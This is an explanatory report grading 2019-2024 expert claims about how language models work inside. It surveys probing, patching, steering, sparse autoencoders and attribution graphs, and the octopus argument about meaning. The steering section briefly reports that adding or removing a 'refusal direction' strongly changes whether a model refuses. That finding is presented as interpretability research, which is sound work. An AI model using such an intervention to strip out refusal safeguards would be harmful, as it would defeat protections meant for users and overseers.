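# How well experts' claims of 2019 to 2024 about the inner workings of language models held up

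## What did experts claim, and how can the claims be graded?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then used to generate text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Between 2019 and 2024, as the models went from research projects to mass-market products, linguists, psychologists, engineers and philosophers made confident public statements about what went on inside them. Some held that the models only recombine words according to statistics, while others held that the models had formed a picture of the world and could reason about it. Hardly anyone could examine a large model's inner workings in detail at the time. Researchers have since learned to do so, at least in part, which makes it possible to check these claims.

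Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) reviewed the ongoing dispute in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. They quoted Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, who wrote that large language models "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". On the other side, they quoted the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, who wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Researchers who answered a survey that year split almost evenly on whether a text-only model could ever understand language.

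Nobody appears to have published a systematic audit of claims about the inner workings of language models. The grades in the following sections are therefore this report's own judgements, and each comes with reasons so that readers can decide whether they agree.

### What a language model is

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each of which may be a whole word or a fragment of one. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4's software cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", while GPT-3's keeps 940 as one token but splits 941 into "9" and "41". They think this quirk explains much of the trouble models have had with arithmetic.

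The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "it" can reflect whatever "it" refers to. A second component then transforms each list further. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. To generate text, software picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

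An older technique, the static word embedding, gives each word one fixed list of numbers, learned from which words occur together. It does not process context, so "bank" gets the same list whether the sentence is about rivers or money. Yet subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". Some of the structure that researchers find in a language model might therefore come from plain word statistics, and anyone who claims that the model derived something through its own processing has to rule out that explanation.

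Training sets the model's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units. They start out random. At each step the model predicts the next token in a real passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training repeats this an enormous number of times, and nobody writes down the rules that the model ends up following. A second stage, post-training, changes the model's behaviour. In one version, people rank sample answers, a separate network learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the model to score well with that network. In another, the model earns rewards for correct answers in subjects where a computer can check them, such as mathematics and programming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gains in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from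 extra computing power at the time of use.

That shift makes the claims harder to grade. Suppose someone wrote in 2020 that a network which only learns to predict text could never do some task. A 2026 model that does the task does not refute the claim if its developers also trained it on checked answers or images. ChatGPT is harder still to use as evidence because it combines models with web access and other software, and a result that comes from a search engine doesn't show what the network can do.

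### Why the training objective does not settle what the network computes

Many sceptics argue that a language model cannot be reasoning because its training objective is only to predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the "Redescription Fallacy". A piano is a set of hammers striking strings, but it can still produce harmony. The sceptics' argument needs a further premise, that nothing that predicts tokens could also reason, and they have often not defended it. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts that developers build and train the models by next-token prediction but argues that the word "just" underrates them.

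Enthusiasts have made the reverse inference, that a model that predicts text so well must have grasped what the text is about. This inference has the same gap, since a program could play tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up its moves in a table of every possible sequence.

Small networks show the gap concretely. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add numbers modulo 59, which is ordinary clock arithmetic on a dial with 59 hours. The networks they analysed most closely place each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, where w is 2πk/59 for some whole number k. From there they diverge. A network with the usual attention mechanism adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates, and gives each candidate answer c the score

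cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. This is the "Clock" method, which earlier researchers had already found. A network whose attention the team had held constant does something less obvious. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in, hence "Pizza". Its score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

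The extra factor shows which method a network uses. It shrinks towards zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. On a 12-hour dial, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint, the centre, but different answers. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the constant-attention network but not in the other. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, against about 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three circles working in parallel.

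So the networks learned the same task from the same training data but computed the answer differently. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) showed that Clock and Pizza are both versions of one more abstract procedure. Groups of units each narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and the overlap between the sets identifies the sum. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of how networks learn multiplication, cites both the distinction between Clock and Pizza and the later unification. Whether two networks use "the same" method depends on how closely one compares them, which also matters for larger models.

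Grokking illustrates the point without this complication. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run while on holiday. For a long time the network seemed only to memorise its training examples, then it abruptly began to answer examples outside its training data. The objective stayed the same throughout, so anyone who had deduced the network's method from it would have been wrong about either the early network or the late one.

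These tiny networks do arithmetic, so they are no evidence of what GPT-4 does with a paragraph of English, which has to be studied directly. Beckmann and Queloz, who reviewed the findings from language models themselves, conclude that verbatim memory, shallow rules of thumb and more structured mechanisms coexist within one model. If so, sweeping claims on either side of the debate are doubtful, because a claim like "the model merely does X" can be right about one task and wrong about the next.

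### Representing, reasoning, planning and understanding

The disputes mixed several questions together. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) report in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that they watched heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

A world model, as the term is used here, is an internal representation of the state of things that a text or a series of moves describes, which the model uses to produce its output. Li and colleagues ask for a simple rule that reads this state off the network's activations, and for evidence that the same rule would work less well on the raw input. The test does not consider performance, so the tic-tac-toe table fails it however well it plays. Nor does it require the ability to simulate the results of an action, so a model could pass by tracking the board without ever looking a move ahead.

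A language model reasons if it reaches an answer through intermediate steps that would also work on an unfamiliar problem, rather than through recall and surface cues. It may write these steps out, as a chain of thought, or carry them out in its activations, which researchers call latent reasoning. Correct answers alone are weak evidence of reasoning. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model must pick the statement that fits an argument. BERT, a Google language model, came close to human scores. One group then noticed that words such as "not" helped to give the answer away. When the group rewrote the test to remove this clue, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing.

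Planning can mean choosing a later word first, such as a rhyme, and then fitting the preceding words to it. It can also mean working out a course of action that leads from a starting point to a goal. Evidence that a model does the first is not evidence that it does the second.

"Understanding" covers all of this and more. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION calculates from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. One scientist credits LOOK-UP with the deeper understanding because it scores higher, and another credits EQUATION because of what is inside it, though they agree on the facts. Other people think understanding requires a causal connection to the world, or conscious experience. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven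 and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, treat understanding as something we attribute to others because doing so helps us predict them. Measuring activations will not settle which of these views is right. A claim that models do or do not understand can therefore be graded only if its author tied the word to something that evidence could support or count against.

### Who made the claims, and how the sample was chosen

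The experts fall into seven overlapping groups, which argued on different grounds. Linguists such as Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots", reasoned from the nature of language and meaning. Cognitive scientists such as Gary Marcus compared the models with human minds and collected the models' mistakes. Machine-learning pioneers such as LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton drew on decades of building networks but reached opposite conclusions. Researchers at the AI laboratories saw the newest models before anyone else, and their employers had a stake in the answer. Theorists worked out mathematically what a network of a given design can compute. Planning researchers, who build programs that find sequences of actions, tested the models on their field's standard puzzles. Interpretability researchers, who take networks apart to see how they work, had the most direct evidence, though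 for years it came mostly from small models.

The sample consists of claims that experts made publicly, on a known date between 2019 and 2024. Each claim had to be worded so that evidence could count against it, and prominent enough for other people to argue with. The sample includes claims from both sceptics and enthusiasts. It leaves out claims about neighbouring subjects, such as the claim that language models can teach us nothing about how humans learn language. Van Dijk and colleagues list this among the critics' recurring points, but it is a claim about humans.

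The sample is not random, so the share of claims that held up does not measure the accuracy of experts in general. It favours prominent claims, which tend to be boldly worded. A linguist who wrote in 2021 that the matter was unclear and would need careful experiments probably attracted little attention, and is probably missing. This makes the experts as a group look more confident than they were.

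### The grading rules

Each claim receives one of four grades, on evidence up to December 2026:

- Held: the evidence supports the claim as its author worded it.
- Held in part: a substantial piece of it survives, but the author put it too broadly or too strongly.
- Failed: the evidence contradicts it.
- Not testable as stated: a verdict would depend on a definition that the author never gave. Some wordings look checkable until one tries.

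This report counts partial verdicts separately because the success rate depends on how they are scored. For example, the annual State of AI Report grades its own forecasts about the AI industry, and of 69 it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits.

Vague claims need some interpretation before they can be graded. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) recommend looking for the most reasonable version that evidence could refute. They warn of the temptation to overstate an opponent's claim and understate a friend's.

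The grader also notes whether each claim is about a whole class of systems or one particular trained system, a distinction Chen and colleagues make. Experts often switched between the two. "GPT-3 cannot do this" is a claim about one model, so a success by GPT-5 does not refute it, but a single good counterexample from any year would refute "No model trained on text can do this."

A claim's conclusion and the reason given for it get separate grades. In an invented example, a critic writes in 2021 that language models get most five-digit sums wrong because they have only memorised sums from the web and have no procedure for carrying a digit. Tests confirm the error rate. Later, a team examines the inner workings of one of the models and finds a working procedure for carrying, which produces errors because the software splits numbers into tokens at irregular places. The same model adds correctly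 when given the digits one at a time. The critic was therefore right about the errors but wrong about their cause. This matters in practice because anyone who trusted the reason would have expected the errors to persist until someone redesigned the network, when changing the tokens was enough. If the critic had written that no text-trained model would ever add five-digit numbers, the conclusion would have been wrong too.

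Hindsight distorts judgements about experts' claims. Armstrong and colleagues looked back at the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers expected rapid progress towards machine intelligence, and at the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field's optimism. They conclude that the Dartmouth forecast should have been the more reliable one by any reasonable standard of the time. It was badly wrong, and Dreyfus was prescient. A grade of "failed" therefore applies to the claim, not to the good sense of the person who made it. How confident that person was entitled to be is a separate question.

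People are also poor judges of their own record. When volunteers checked the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions, Armstrong and colleagues found that the predictions had done surprisingly well but that Kurzweil's own scoring was very inaccurate. Outside scoring has limits too. In 2026 a writer who goes by davegoldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT score 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the checkable claims, but the tally covers only one person, and his claims range over the whole AI industry. No panel of volunteers checked the grades in this report, which is a reason to read the argument for each grade before relying on it.

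People can also change their criteria after seeing the results. A sceptic who said that models have no internal picture of the world may, when researchers find one, decide that it is too crude to count. An enthusiast can lower the bar until any correlation between activations and the world counts as a world model, a standard that static word embeddings would meet. Mitchell and Krakauer anticipated this problem in 2022 when they asked whether it would still make sense to speak of "shortcuts" if statistical correlations came to match everything that human understanding can do. The standard for grading a claim is the one that its author's words and examples implied when it was published. If the author later revised that standard, the original claim keeps its grade and the revision counts as a new claim.

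## How do researchers find out what happens inside a model?

Anyone who has a copy of a language model can record every number it computes, but the numbers come without labels. The larger version of BERT produces 1,024 of them for each token at each layer, and none is marked "verb" or "Paris". Most of the methods researchers have developed either read information off these numbers or change them and watch what happens to the output. Reading them is easier but proves less, and some of the published evidence about the inside of language models comes only from reading.

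### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small separate model that predicts some property of a text from a language model's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether the activations distinguish nouns from verbs. They run the language model on sentences whose words people have labelled, and save the activation for each word at one layer. They then train the probe, but not the language model, on most of the saved activations and test it on the rest.

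The simplest kind is the linear probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the activation and ŷ is the probe's prediction. W is a table of weights with one row per possible label. Each row gives a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and b shifts the sums up or down. The function g turns them into probabilities, or leaves them alone if the property is a quantity such as latitude. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the errors on the labelled examples. A weighted sum can't do much work of its own, so if a linear probe succeeds, the activations probably hold the property in an accessible form.

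In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) used a variant of this method to look for the grammatical structure of whole sentences, which linguists draw as a tree linking each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "store" is next to "was", but the chef is the one who is out of food. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's blog post about the work, counts one link in the tree between "chef" and "was" but four between "store" and "was". Hewitt and Manning asked whether the distances between BERT's activations matched the trees, even though BERT never received any trees in training.

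Since activations hold a great deal besides grammar, they trained a matrix B to pick out the relevant part and measured distances there:

d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ)).

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for two words in a sentence. Training adjusted B, which was the same for every sentence, to bring the squared distance as close as possible to the number of links between the words in trees drawn by people. On new sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, Hewitt and Manning calculated the distance between every pair of words, connected all the words with the shortest possible set of links, and compared these links with the human tree. With the best BERT layer, 82.5% of the links were right. Letting B keep more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the results further, so the trees seem to take up a fairly small part of the activation.

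### Why a successful probe can mislead

The figure of 82.5% means little without a baseline. Linking each word to the next one gets 48.9% of the links right, because English words often depend on their neighbours. Hewitt and Manning also took context-free word vectors from ELMo, an older model, and passed them through an untrained layer with random weights. The probe scored 59.8% on the output. The evidence that training produced grammatical structure is therefore the gap of about 23 points between 59.8% and 82.5%. Static word embeddings provide a similar baseline for probes that read a city's location.

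Another worry is that the probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) found a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations, using a set of 45 labels. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 labels to every word in the vocabulary, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

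| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network is very slightly more accurate than the linear probe, but it also memorised nearly all the nonsense labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a conclusion about the model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have done well on the first layer partly because individual words are easier to recognise there.

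*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task gives it the same random label every time, so the ideal probe for that task simply memorises each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed a measure that combines a probe's accuracy with the effort needed to achieve it. By this measure, a property that only a complicated probe can extract is weakly encoded, even if the probe is highly accurate.

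Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them to test for the particular shortcut they are worried about. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from one step of a written chain of thought will help when researchers copy it into another run of the model. Activations from early steps help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position in the chain. The researchers therefore shuffled the true labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.

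A probe can pass such a test and still detect something other than what its designers intended. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) took probes trained to find grammatical structure in ordinary sentences and tested them on grammatical nonsense like Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". If the probes detected only grammar, they should have scored as well on the nonsense as on ordinary sentences. One probe's score fell by 15.4 points on average across the models, and with BERT its lead over the baselines shrank by 53%, though in most cases some lead remained. The probes had apparently relied partly on what words mean, such as which nouns tend to go with which verbs.

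Even when a probe reads exactly the right property, the model may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These were not language models, but the same problem applies to probing language models. One version of the training data contained only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with any judgement. Probes could still tell past from present in these networks' activations 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well on these networks as on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word embeddings trained beforehand. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, probes identified the tense correctly only 60% to 63% of the time.

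### Changing activations and watching the output

Researchers test whether a model uses some information by changing that information while the model runs. Suppose a toy model continues "The keys" with "are" and "The key" with "is". At one layer, its activation is a list of three numbers, A, B and C, which are (2, 3, 1) after "The keys" and (−2, −3, 1) after "The key". The next layer doubles A to get the score for "are" minus the score for "is", and ignores B and C.

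A probe that reads A tells singular from plural perfectly, and so does a probe that reads B. Only an intervention shows the difference:

| Text and intervention | Activation | "Are" minus "is" | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys", unchanged | (2, 3, 1) | 4 | are |
| "The key", unchanged | (−2, −3, 1) | −4 | is |
| "The keys", A removed | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | either |
| "The keys", B removed | (2, 0, 1) | 4 | are |
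| "The key", A copied from "The keys" | (2, −3, 1) | 4 | are |
| "The key", B copied from "The keys" | (−2, 3, 1) | −4 | is |
| "The key", (4, 6, 0) added | (2, 3, 1) | 4 | are |

In a real model the information rarely sits in a single number, so researchers remove a direction. If w is the direction that a probe reads, they replace the activation h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which leaves nothing along w. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT and measured how much its word predictions suffered. How well a probe could read a property turned out not to correlate with how much the property mattered to BERT's task. That is a serious problem for anyone who has inferred from a probe's accuracy that a model relies on something.

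Removal can also mislead researchers. Suppose the toy model had a backup component that used B whenever A was missing. Removing A would then change nothing, and a careless researcher would conclude that the model did not use A. Removing a direction from a real model can also damage other information that lies along it.

Copying part of an activation from one run into another is called patching. Researchers often report how much of the difference between the two runs the patch carries over:

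(patched score − original score) / (source score − original score).

In the toy model, copying A gives (4 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 1, the whole difference, while copying B gives 0. Patching is often more informative than removal because it lets the researcher test a specific prediction. Deleting almost anything may spoil an output, but here the researcher predicts that the model will produce the ungrammatical "The key are".

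In steering, researchers add a direction v to the model's activation h, usually at an adjustable strength α, which gives h + αv. A common choice for v is the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on another. For the toy model, this difference is (4, 6, 0). Adding it at full strength changes "is" to "are", while adding a quarter of it leaves "is" in place. The larger entry, 6, has no effect on the result, so a steering direction can work even when most of it contributes nothing.

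The same procedure works on large models. Barez and colleagues describe a direction obtained by comparing requests that a model refuses with requests that it answers. Adding or removing that direction strongly affects whether the model refuses. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to show the limits of such a result. It supports the claim that intervening at that point changes refusal under the conditions tested, but it does not establish that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for unfamiliar kinds of request. They also cite cases in which a probe read a direction accurately but steering along it did not reliably change behaviour.

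In a fuller test, researchers check whether a set of components is necessary, meaning that removing it disrupts the behaviour, and sufficient, meaning that it produces the behaviour even when they scramble everything else. Small sets rarely meet both conditions in full. According to Barez and colleagues, the sets that researchers find typically account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

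### Splitting activations into features

All these interventions require researchers to know what they are looking for. Examining a real network's units one at a time helps little, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so it has to spread each concept across many units.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns an activation h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from z:

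z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)
ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the rebuilt activation ĥ as close as possible to h while charging a price for every non-zero entry. In a common version it minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zₖ|,

where λ sets the price. Each entry of z is a candidate feature. To name it, a person or another language model reads passages in which the feature is active and looks for what they have in common, such as references to Texas.

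A feature's name is a guess. Joshi and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder finds one way to break activations into parts, which may not be the only way or match how the model computes. A good label predicts where a feature will be active, but not what the feature does. Automatic labelling can score well even on random structure. Sparse autoencoders have also been disappointing on some practical tasks.

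A sparse autoencoder describes the activation at one point in the network but does not show how the model gets from there to the next point. To show that, researchers train a transcoder, which takes the input to one component of the network and reproduces the component's output through a similar list of features. The transcoder can then replace the component.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Their transcoder, which had 30 million features across all the layers, replaced the components that transform each token's activation. They kept the original model's attention and called the result a replacement model. Wherever it failed to reproduce the original, they added a correction called an "error node", which nobody can interpret.

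For a given prompt, the team then drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, and its links show how strongly each feature raises or lowers another. A link's strength depends on how active the first feature is and how strongly the second responds to what the first adds to the activations. Because a full graph is too large to read, the researchers cut the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

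One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Since the graph describes the replacement model, the team then tested the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had identified from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that a representation of the state helped to produce the answer. It doesn't rule out the direct path, and the researchers concluded that both paths contributed.

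Outsiders could not repeat the experiment on Claude because its weights are private. But Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced software that draws attribution graphs for models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, later published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

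Newer tools are meant to put activations into words more directly. Barez and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. It works best in the middle layers and less well for concepts that take several tokens. Other researchers train a second language model to answer questions about activations in plain English. This second model may reconstruct the original prompt from the activation and infer a plausible answer from the prompt, much as a large probe may solve the task itself. Recent studies found this failure to be severe and widespread.

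### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues were unusually frank about how much their method leaves out. They got satisfying insight from "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They call the examples existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in the model they studied on a specific prompt. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but do not guarantee it.

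Some of the gaps come from the design. The graphs treat attention as fixed, so they do not show why the model drew on one earlier word rather than another. Error nodes can hide part of the computation. Grouping features by hand requires judgement, and the team calls its published diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications". The team chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which left less room to fit the interpretation to the results. However, it did not register its hypotheses in advance.

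The interventions are also weaker evidence than they may look. The team's technique holds the activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Effects on later features can disagree with it, either because the graph missed another mechanism or because a chain of influence in the replacement model does not exist in the original. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the answer "Sacramento", and less on changes in intermediate features.

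### A ladder of evidence

Joshi and colleagues borrow a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates observing that two things go together from showing that changing one changes the other. Evidence on one rung does not support a claim on the next. The later sections use a longer ladder, adapted to claims about language models:

1. **Behaviour only.** The model gives the right outputs. It may have got them by recall, by surface cues or by something more structured.
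2. **Decodable.** A probe can read the property from the activations. The probe may be doing the work, or the property may follow from simple word statistics.
3. **Decodable beyond a baseline.** The probe does clearly better than it does on random labels, untrained networks or static word embeddings, whichever is the relevant rival explanation. The sentence trees in BERT reach this rung, though the nonsense sentences weaken the case. The model may still ignore the information.
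4. **Causally used.** Changing the representation changes the output in the way the researchers predicted. The swap from Texas to California belongs here.
5. **Used generally.** The causal result holds across many inputs, including unfamiliar ones, and across several models.

Different claims need different levels of evidence. A causal result in one model is enough for a counterexample, but the claim that "language models represent the state of the world" needs evidence of general use, because results from a single model and a handful of prompts could be exceptions. A probe alone cannot establish that a model has a world model, as defined earlier, because the definition requires the model to use the representation.

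Failing to find a structure inside a model is weaker evidence than finding one. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a property is absent, because the model may represent it in a form that the probe cannot read. When an attribution graph shows no intermediate step, the step may lie in the attention or in an error node. A failed search therefore gives only modest support to a sceptic's claim that models lack some internal structure, unless the search method has reliably found such structure where it was known to exist.

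## Can a system trained only on text learn meaning?

Some sceptics thought they could tell that a language model had not learned meaning without looking inside it. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". "A priori" here means that the claim rests on argument rather than experiment and applies to every such system, however large. Their argument became the best-known case against the models, and a year later Bender and three co-authors based the phrase "stochastic parrot" on it.

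### The octopus

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

which is a set of pairs (e, i). Each e is an expression, and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. If someone says "Open the window!", e is the sentence and i is, roughly, the wish to have a particular window open. To understand the sentence is to get from e to i. The intent always concerns something outside language, though this can be as abstract as a bank account. A language model, as they define it, is any system trained only to predict strings of text, so it sees a great many e's and no i's.

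"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses a story as its main illustration. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and pretends to be B. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A wrote about similar things. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help. The octopus can't offer anything useful because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

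Bender and Koller tried two such prompts on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They asked it five times to continue a passage in which a survivalist advises someone who has some sticks and is facing a bear. One continuation began "Take one stick and punch the bear", another recommended placing the sticks over one's head, and none of the five would have helped. They also gave it "Three plus five equals". It continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

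Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only on form. It does not cover systems that also get something else, such as photographs paired with captions or conversations marked as successful or unsuccessful. It also does not cover a learner that can use unit tests, which are short pieces of code that specify what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller call this "partial grounding", where grounding means a connection between words and what they are about.

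### Three plus five

The arithmetic prediction failed before the paper was presented in July 2020. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 that May, and it was a "pure LM" because it was trained only to predict text. When its prompt included some worked examples, GPT-3 got all 2,000 two-digit additions right and 80.2% of three-digit additions. Copying can't explain much of this, since a search of the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit sums found only 17. Accuracy fell to about 10% for five-digit additions, and GPT-3 often failed to carry a one.

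Later models had less trouble. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four of them before instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3 scored 100% on simple addition, OLMo 2 7B scored 99% and Gemma 2 9B scored 98.5%.

The bear example is harder to score because it has no single right answer. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges cites an early version of GPT-4, reportedly trained only on text, that was asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. It put the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid, laid the laptop on top to make a flat surface, then added the bottle and the nail. This is one chosen example, and that version of GPT-4 may not have been a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition. Still, it is the kind of practical problem the octopus was supposed to be unable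 to solve, and Gyges notes that text-only models have since answered thousands of similar questions, though not always well.

A defender of the general argument can reply that arithmetic was a badly chosen example, because written sums come with their answers, so a text full of sums resembles a set of unit tests. That may well be right, but it preserves the argument by conceding that ordinary text contains some of the grounding it was supposed to lack.

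### Whether text carries enough information

Gyges calls the argument circular. If meaning is defined as involving something outside language, and the training data is only language, then the conclusion follows from the definition and no observation could count against it.

This is a little unfair. People regularly learn about things they can't observe from things they can. The definition only puts communicative intents outside the text. To conclude that nobody could learn them from text, one must also assume that the text carries too little information to infer them. Bender and Koller assume this because people keep finding new things to say, so the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". But a learner that has found a rule doesn't need to memorise every case, as GPT-3 showed by adding three-digit numbers.

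Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares the octopus to an astronomer. Astronomers saw points of light moving across the sky without knowing why. Many theories fitted the observations, including wrong ones with the earth at the centre, and a preference for simple theories helped astronomers choose between them. An octopus with the same preference might settle on the simplest account of life above the water that explains the messages. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has given a clear reason why it couldn't succeed, not that it would.

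William Merrill and colleagues (2021) studied the question mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They asked whether a learner that sees assertions, such as a line of code stating that two expressions are equal, could work out in general which expressions have the same meaning. It can for languages like simple arithmetic, where "5 + 3" has the same value wherever it occurs. In most programming languages, values depend on context, so x may be 2 on one line and 7 on another. For some languages with this property, no algorithm can do this.

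This limit is real but narrow. It applies only to a perfect solution for every expression in the language, so it is consistent with a learner that is right nearly all the time. The result also undercuts the "a priori" claim, because it identifies a class of languages for which form is enough, at least to recover which expressions mean the same.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill went further in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), rejecting the assumption that meaning has to consist in a link to things in the world. On their view, which philosophers call conceptual role semantics, a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Someone can know what a postage stamp is by knowing how it relates to letters, prices and post offices. They therefore thought that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. They added that one can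 tell whether a model does so only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its design, training data or objective.

### Colours, directions and robots

Researchers have done this for a few kinds of words. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the distances between colour names in the activations of language models trained only on text with the distances between the same colours in a standard colour space, where distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The two sets of distances matched better than chance would predict, and warm colours matched better than cool ones. How well a colour matched depended partly on how often its name appears in set phrases, so word statistics may explain some of the result. Nobody changed the activations to test whether the models used this structure, so the study's evidence is only correlational.

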